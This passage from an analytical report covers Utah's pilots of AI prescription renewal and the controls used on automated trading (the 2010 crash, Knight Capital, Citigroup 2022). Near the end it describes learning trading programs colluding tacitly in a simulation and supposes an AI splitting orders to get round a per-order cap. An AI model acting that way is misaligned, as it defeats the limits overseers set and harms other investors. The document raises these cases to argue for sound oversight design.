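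A higher rate of agreement between reviewers and the AI wouldn't necessarily be better, since it could also come from tired reviewers. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If that is about nine times in ten, some of the disagreement with the AI is ordinary variation between physicians.

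This makes it hard to choose a pass mark. The Doctronic agreement lists how often the AI agrees with physicians as a benchmark but sets no required percentage. A later pilot by Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, requires agreement above 98% for the first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Legion's AI can therefore disagree with physicians on at most four of the first 250 requests. Doctronic's 91% would fall far short of that standard, though a human physician might also fail to meet it.

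The data can't show how safely the AI would act alone, because physicians were still reviewing its proposals. After three months, the office also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Those measurements matter because the case for the pilot depends on patients missing fewer doses. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US. Even if that figure is right, the pilot still has to show that faster renewals prevent some of those deaths.

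### Objections and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, it argued that every refill requires clinical judgement and that, without reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

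The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that physicians were reviewing every renewal in phase 1, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and invited the board to examine the data and future proposals.

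This answered the demand for immediate suspension well, but it didn't settle the board's main objection, which is strongest once physicians stop approving each renewal. The advocacy group Public Citizen made that point in May in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians, which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

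The board's argument also depends on what happens without the AI. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Where that is true, an AI that asks about side effects every time may reassess patients more thoroughly than the present system does. But it can only ask about what patients know. As a comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out, a pharmacist, unlike the AI, can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

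Responsibility for mistakes is less clear than for eye screening. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, patients keep their right to sue, and companies must have insurance or insure themselves. The office also calls the licensing standards for those physicians "untouched", but in the Doctronic agreement the state promises not to enforce several conduct rules against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber. That is fair to physicians who never see the case, but the name on the prescription then provides little professional accountability. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor, notes in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't yet worked out who is liable. Mello considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns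 that one approved use of AI can quickly lead to many more.

### Tighter rules and wider authority

The state has since made phase 1 stricter. Doctronic could originally seek to advance after 250 renewals in total, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can advance.

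This is a clear improvement. If only ten of the first 250 renewals had been for blood thinners, the error rate for those drugs could plausibly be as high as about 26%, even if all ten were correct. With 250 correct renewals for those drugs, the error rate is probably below 1.2%, though a sample of that size could still miss rare but dangerous mistakes, as could the short pilot in the payments office.

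The office also removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used for headaches. It has started an independent evaluation of the pilot, including outside validation of the reported data. New proposals will also go to outside evaluators, whose role the state announced on 5 October 2026 (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). These steps address the weakness of the five-month figures if the evaluators see what patients reported and not just the AI's notes. Doctronic's first term was due to end in October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the state.

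Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that Utah approved three new pilots that could eventually operate without a person reviewing each case. The boldest is Nolla Health's, in which an AI diagnoses acne from facial images and starts treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes its stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 500 after the AI issues them, and later check only a sample.

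Nolla's AI has more authority than Doctronic's but can do much less harm. It can choose only from preapproved skin treatments for adults and must exclude patients who have severe acne, are pregnant, or are breastfeeding. Before it may act first, the state requires that it agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a reason to stop. A wrong cream may irritate the skin until the patient stops using it, but a wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill. The office's own rule is to demand more evidence when harm is harder to undo, so some of Doctronic's renewals should get more scrutiny than Nolla's new prescriptions.

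### Where US law separates advice from decisions

Utah can waive only its own laws. Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), leaves the company subject to federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that this raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review.

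Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's record or published guidelines. It must support a health professional rather than a patient. The professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

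The FDA used to expect software exempt from device rules to offer several options. Since January 2026, it hasn't intended to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions for exemption. It has treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, because a professional may not have time to review the reasoning.

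Eye-screening software, automated insulin pumps and defibrillators are therefore all medical devices. An AI that sends prescription renewals straight to a pharmacy doesn't appear to qualify for the exemption, because no professional reviews its recommendation first. Nolla's AI probably doesn't qualify even while physicians approve every prescription, because it analyses images to make a diagnosis.

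The FDA has nevertheless signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbots. The renewal pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA's choice not to intervene, which it could reverse.

The legal test also depends on whether a professional can review a recommendation, not on whether anyone does. A program that shows its reasoning to a doctor with 30 seconds per case could legally count as advice while in practice making most of the decisions.

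### Why these systems work

Reversibility can't be the main reason these systems succeed, since a defibrillator's shock is irreversible and an insulin dose nearly so. Fast feedback matters a great deal for insulin, because a new reading arrives within five minutes and the pump can respond before a small mistake grows. Eye screening lacks this feedback, and a missed case may stay hidden for a year or more, but screening still helps because many patients would otherwise have no exam.

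The three established devices each perform a narrow task with few permitted actions, and researchers could test them against a clear standard before they acted alone. This supports the prediction about limits, although the limits work partly because engineers knew which mistakes would be dangerous. Defibrillators support the prediction about urgency, but Moss's trial showed that a machine can also act too soon.

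Easy cases also explain part of the success. Selecting them is a strength when the device recognises and declines the hard ones, as when screening software rejects a blurred photograph, but a weakness when researchers exclude hard cases from a trial that the device later has to handle in a clinic. Doctronic's AI escalated 28% of requests, so it selects its cases, but the agreement figures don't measure how many hard ones it failed to recognise. The state could measure this before phase 3 by planting requests with an outdated dose or an unreported side effect and counting how many the AI, the physicians and the pharmacists each stop.

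## Automated trading and its limits, halts and cancelled trades

Traders handed decisions to machines earlier than doctors did, and on a far larger scale. On the main stock exchanges, programs now choose when to trade, at what price and in what quantity, and nobody approves individual orders. Exchanges record the precise time of every order, so when something goes wrong, investigators can work out which limits held, who saw the warnings and what it cost to undo the damage.

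### Why nobody approves each order

Suppose a program is offering to sell a share at £10.00 when news arrives that makes it worth £10.02. The program's owner loses 2p unless the program withdraws the offer before another program buys the share. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, measured these races between programs from exchange messages, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, had about one race a minute, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. They most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 25,000 times as long.

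Some crashes end before anyone could intervene. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) counted 18,520 extreme price moves and found frequent crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds, which it attributes to machines trading with each other. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to 2021, when machines did almost all the trading. It notes that human traders may also set off some of these events, so speed alone doesn't show that a machine caused one.

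Trades like these would lose nearly all their value if they had to wait for approval. Others are less urgent. A pension fund selling shares over an afternoon could wait a minute for a manager's approval, but its program may split the sale into thousands of small orders, so the manager approves the overall instruction and leaves the individual orders to the program. Most of the large failures have happened in this less urgent kind of trading.

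Most trading programs, including all those in the three events below, follow fixed rules. Such programs cannot recognize an absurd instruction or look for a way around a limit. Their failures are good evidence of how fast mistakes grow and which barriers stop them, but weaker evidence of how a general AI would behave. A general AI might question an absurd order, but it might also learn to keep each order just below the size that triggers a check.

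### 6 May 2010: a program told to ignore the price

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, produced jointly by the US futures regulator (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), attributes a large role in the fall to one selling program.

At 2:32 pm in New York, an investment fund began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The fund set a computer program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

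That rule makes sense only if high volume means many willing buyers. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. But high-speed traders had started passing the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the rule, the program could sell about 2,400 more contracts in response, although almost nobody new was buying. It finished the whole sale in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same fund had needed more than five hours for a sale of that size, using people and several programs that took account of price and time.

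At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, because the next trades would have moved the price outside a set range. Traders could still enter and withdraw orders during the pause. More buyers appeared, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then rose. CME Group, which owns the exchange, points out that share prices kept falling after futures prices had stopped. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also describe the pause as the turning point for futures.

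The pause did not affect trading in individual shares. The New York Stock Exchange had its own way of slowing trade in a falling share, but other exchanges didn't have to follow, so orders went to them instead. As a result, shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, sold for one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the futures pause had ended, according to CME Group's timeline of the day. Some trading firms had left offers at absurd prices to meet a duty to quote continuously, and once the real buyers had gone, automatic orders reached those offers.

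The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 pm.

Investigators still disagree about how much the selling program contributed. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that day without intending to complete them, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. Whatever started the fall, the program was badly suited to it because it sold faster as trading became more frantic.

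### 1 August 2012: Knight Capital's four million trades

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, made millions of trades that nobody had asked for, unlike the fund in 2010, whose trades were intended but happened too fast. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

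Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had sent these smaller orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg.

In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg. The function no longer had the counter that tracked filled orders, so it kept sending small orders for customers whose orders it had already filled.

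In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades for each order. The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of a single order would not have stopped them. Having someone approve the customer orders would not have helped either, because there was nothing wrong with them. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

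Between about 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they passed that amount within the first second. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The screen staff were watching didn't show the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

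Staff then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

Knight could not undo most of its mistaken trades. MPR News' *Firm says it has fixed cause of trading glitch* (2012) reports that the New York Stock Exchange examined trades in about 140 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, including Wizzard Software, which had jumped from $3.50 to $14.76. The cancelled trades were at least 30% away from the opening price, and most of Knight's trades were much closer to it. The people on the other side of those trades had bought or sold at a plausible price and had no reason to suspect a mistake.

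Knight therefore had to trade out of the unwanted positions, losing more than $460 million, or about 7% of their value. These trades compensated for the mistake, in the sense used earlier, but could not restore Knight's starting position. Other financial firms rescued it, and its shareholders lost 70% of their equity, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

### 2 May 2022: Citigroup's $444 billion basket

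Knight's staff mostly missed their warnings, whereas a Citigroup trader in London had 711 warnings on screen and clicked past all of them. Two British regulators reconstructed that morning's events, in the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade, but at 8:54 typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, and the result was a basket of orders in 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

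One field on the screen should have exposed the mistake by showing the basket's value. But the field's price feed was down that morning, so the software used a price of −1 and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was looking for 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 8:56 a box appeared with the 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were for hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft, and the trader overrode all of them with one click. The list included a warning about the basket's total value, but because of the missing price it showed only that the total could not be found. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last box that showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale.

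| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected on arrival in the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended automatically after selling began | 242 | $163bn |
| Never suspended, still for sale when cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Actually sold, across nearly all the orders | 283 | $1.4bn |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value. The program that carried out the sale also limited the damage, because it was spreading the orders over the rest of the day. Even so, Citigroup sold about 24 times what it intended, and an index of continental European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes. The bank lost $48 million, or 3.4% of the amount sold.

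Two teams should have noticed the trader's mistake. One was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market fell, people on that desk phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out who was selling. The second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, got no answer, and followed up four hours later. The trader had already seen a strange figure in another system at 9:07, found the mistake, and cancelled the orders at 9:10.

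Citigroup's New York desk had a limit on the total value of a basket, introduced in 2013 and set at $4 billion by 2022. London had no such limit. Its hard limit of $2 billion on each order in principle allowed a basket of 349 orders to reach almost $700 billion. After the incident Citigroup cut the order limit to $250 million, which would still have allowed a basket of that size to reach $87 billion, and added the $4 billion basket limit. The two regulators fined Citigroup almost £62 million in total. The Prudential Regulation Authority had been raising concerns about the bank's trading controls since 2018.

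### Limits before an order leaves the firm

US law already required Knight to have the kind of limit that would have saved it. Under SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, a broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls designed to block orders that would put a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch duplicate orders and orders of the wrong price or size, whether individually or over a short period. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

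A limit on the total has to include orders that are still waiting. Suppose a broker with a $10 million limit holds positions of $8 million and has another $3 million of purchases waiting at the exchange. If its software counts only the positions, it will accept $2 million more, and the total can reach $13 million. The SEC found that the limits of some of Knight's trading groups left out waiting orders.

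Before the rule took effect, Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. Its staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk mistakenly used test data for live prices, and it fixed only that system. It also had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, so it knew how to build them. Unless someone else checks, a legal duty to set limits protects only against the failures a firm anticipates.

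Limits also need periodic review. Citigroup had a control that suspended orders in a stock once its price had moved 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, staff raised the threshold to 15% so that the control would stop interrupting ordinary trading. That was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed the change for two years. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion, and the FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at 5%.

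It is hard to know how often limits succeed, because regulators write reports about the mistakes that get through, while a blocked order usually loses nobody money and leaves no public record. The Citigroup notices are useful because they include figures for both what the controls stopped and what they let through.

The 2022 crash in the Nordic markets led European regulators to look at limits more widely. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* describes their joint 2024 review of how investment firms control orders before trading.

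### Switching a program off

If a limit fails, somebody has to stop the program. The chapter on *Resilience of Trading Systems* in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange they use. This ability is known in the regulation as "kill functionality". *Kill functionality* (2017), published by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, describes it as essential to managing risk.

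Cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades, so delay in using the kill switch is expensive. Knight's loss averaged about $10 million for each minute its router kept running. At Citigroup, one person who knew exactly what was wrong still took about three minutes and several attempts to cancel the basket.

People also have good reasons to hesitate before disconnecting a system. A broker that disconnects leaves its customers' orders unfilled, and a bank that stops halfway through offsetting a risk is still exposed to the other half. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when technical staff should disconnect a faulty system. A firm can set in advance a loss or position at which the software disconnects itself, so nobody has to decide while the market is moving.

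The EU rules also require a firm to be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. Knight's staff couldn't quickly tell where the new trades were coming from, because the account where positions were building up also collected trades from other sources. For 45 minutes, they had the power to stop the faulty program but didn't know which program it was.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

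Firms' own controls can't stop a fall that many firms cause together, so exchanges have limits too. After the crash of May 2010, US exchanges began to pause trading in any large company's shares when the price moved too far in five minutes. When the SEC (2010) extended the scheme to more shares, it explained that the pauses were meant to attract new buyers and sellers and let them find a reasonable price. In a statement reproduced by the law firm CMS (2012), Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, credited these pauses with limiting the damage from Knight's orders.

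Price bands replaced the pauses from 2013. The exchanges now refuse any trade too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band is 5% for large companies' shares and 10% for most others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes on every exchange, so orders can't move to an exchange that is still trading, as they did in 2010.

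Price bands can make a market harder to understand when hundreds of them take effect at once, even if each pause follows the rules. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders who couldn't get prices for the shares couldn't tell what the funds were worth, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

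A separate rule stops trading across the whole market. Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility* (2012) notes that the original version, from 1988, had stopped trading only once, in 1997, and not in May 2010. Under the current version, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A 7% fall stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

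| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below its level at the halt. This doesn't mean the halts failed, since prices had good reason to fall and nobody would want a rule that prevented it. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed trading as intended. They may have, but that is hard to tell from four halts and no comparable days without one.

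Some economists think that trading halts can bring on the steep falls they are meant to prevent, an argument Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out in 1994. Suppose an investor needs to raise cash today and the market is down 6%. If the fall reaches 7%, she will be unable to sell for 15 minutes and may get a worse price afterwards, so she sells now. If thousands of others do the same, their selling causes the halt they feared.

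In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5% and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the market fell 5% within a quarter of an hour, reopened after the halt, and reached 7% about two minutes later. The authorities suspended the rule after four days of trading. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, but the thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had little time to sell.

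The American thresholds are further apart, and the second one doesn't seem to have caused further falls in 2020. On 16 March the index closed 12% lower, one percentage point short of another halt, which it never triggered. One day is too little evidence to settle the argument, but it suggests that the spacing of thresholds matters.

The length of a halt also determines who can use it. The five-second halt in 2010 gave programs time to send new orders, but it was far too short for anyone to find out what was happening. In 15 minutes, people can read the news, telephone their clients and change their programs' instructions.

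### Who pays for a cancelled trade

Exchanges can cancel a completed trade, whereas a hospital can't take back a drug it has given and a general can't take back a missile that has been fired. But the other party may already have acted on the trade.

Suppose a share was worth $40 just before a crash like that of May 2010, and exchanges cancel every trade at least 60% below that price, or $16 or less. During the crash, a trader buys 1,000 shares at $15 and sells them a minute later at $30, for an apparent profit of $15,000. The exchange then cancels the purchase but lets the sale stand. The trader now owes 1,000 shares and has to buy them at $40, so the cancellation has turned the profit into a $10,000 loss for someone who was buying when almost nobody else would.

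The regulators' report on the May 2010 crash warned that traders may be less willing to trade during a crash if they don't know which trades will stand. Exchanges had chosen the 60% threshold for cancelling trades only after the crash, so nobody could plan around it. The SEC therefore approved more objective rules in September 2010. As Financial Planning describes them, once a circuit breaker had stopped trading in a share, exchanges would cancel trades at least 10% away from the price that triggered it for shares up to $25, 5% away for shares between $25 and $50, and 3% away for more expensive shares.

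Clear rules help honest traders only if the authorities keep to them when a large firm is in trouble. Schapiro said of Knight that there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from its mistakes. Cancelling all of Knight's trades would have saved the firm at the expense of people who had traded with it in good faith and then made other trades based on those. Other brokers would also have learned that the exchange would cover losses from careless software. After the crash of May 2022, Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, likewise let the trades stand.

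Cancelled trades complicate the earlier comparison between asking first and checking later, in which *c* was the cost of undoing a wrong action. Cancelling a trade can reduce a firm's own *c* to almost nothing while other people bear the cost. A firm that counted only its own costs would give its programs too much freedom.

### Trading programs that learn

Newer programs work out their own strategies, and some of the safeguards above barely address what they may learn. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji let several programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market. Although the programs could not communicate and had not been told to cooperate, they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, which earned all of them higher profits.

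Dou and colleagues found two ways this could happen. When there was little random trading, a program could detect from the price that a rival had traded more aggressively, and it responded by doing the same until both were worse off. When there was a lot, prices revealed too little for that, but programs that lost money on an aggressive trade through bad luck avoided such trades from then on, so they never learned that such trades were usually profitable. The second route requires no sophistication, so making the programs simpler would not prevent it.

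Limits on the size or price of orders would not stop trading programs from colluding in this way, because each order is ordinary, and there is no wrong trade to cancel. The programs do what their owners want, while other investors get worse prices. The evidence so far is a simulation with a few simple programs and very long training, and it doesn't show that such collusion is happening on real exchanges.

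Language models have also started to trade. In October 2025 a company called Nof1 gave each of six models $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency futures without anyone approving the trades. After about two and a half weeks, two had made money, with the better one gaining 22%, and the other four had lost between 31% and 63%. Better models have since replaced all six, and the results of a single short contest with borrowed money mostly reflect luck. But the contest shows how much an unsupervised model can lose in a few weeks if nobody limits its losses.

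In a simulated market described in Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), language models followed the strategy in their instructions whether or not it made money. This is useful to a manager who has thought the instructions through, but a model that sold 9% of volume regardless of price, as instructed, would do no better than the program that did this in 2010. Lopez-Lira also warns that models may respond alike to similar prompts, in which case many firms could sell at the same time without having planned it.

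Regulators have mostly responded by applying their existing rules and naming new risks. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, listed the risk that AI agents act without human approval or beyond the authority their user intended.

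In February, ESMA (2026) published guidance on supervising algorithmic trading in the EU. It covers limits, testing and the use of outside suppliers, and touches on AI. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading still counts as algorithmic when people intervene, as long as an algorithm determines any feature of the order, such as its timing or price. A bank therefore can't avoid the rules on limits and testing by having a trader click "OK" on each of an AI's orders. That seems wise given what happened at Citigroup. The guidance isn't binding, as CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes, but firms can expect their supervisors to follow it.

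### How the predictions fare

The Citigroup case gives unusually direct support to the prediction that limits do better than case-by-case approval, because people and automatic controls dealt with the same mistake. The trader approved it three times and the monitoring teams never stopped it, while the hard blocks removed more than half of it before any reached the market. The comparison is somewhat unfair to human approval, since almost no one could properly review a list of 711 warnings, and doctors likewise learn to override alerts when they get too many poor ones. But the last box contained a single clear total, and it didn't stop the mistake either.

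Knight and Citigroup also support the prediction that totals need separate limits. A cap on single orders would have let through all of Knight's 100-share trades, and Citigroup's cap on single orders let through $196 billion. In the crash of 2010, a limit on the total was not enough. The fund sold exactly the 75,000 contracts it had set as its total, but it did harm because it sold them so fast. A limit on the total should therefore come with a limit on the pace, or an instruction to stop when the price falls too far. Limits inside one firm also don't restrict the combined trading of many firms, which only the exchanges' halts can limit.

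Firms have another reason to limit totals if their trading program can learn. The fixed programs in these events never adjusted their behaviour to the limits. An AI rewarded for completing large sales could learn by trial and error to get past a cap on each order, for example by splitting a $3 billion sale into two orders of $1.5 billion. A cap on the total, enforced by separate software, would apply whether or not the AI split the sale.

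The third prediction was that reversal works only where an institution provides it. Exchanges have the records and authority to reverse trades, and in 2010 they cancelled more than 20,000. In 2012 they had the same powers but mostly declined to use them. The prediction is correct but incomplete, because an institution that can undo a mistake may also have good reasons to refuse. A firm that checks a program's trades only after they are made should therefore assume that they will stand, and budget for the cost of trading out of them. That cost was about 3% of the amount traded by mistake at Citigroup and 7% at Knight, where it brought down the firm.
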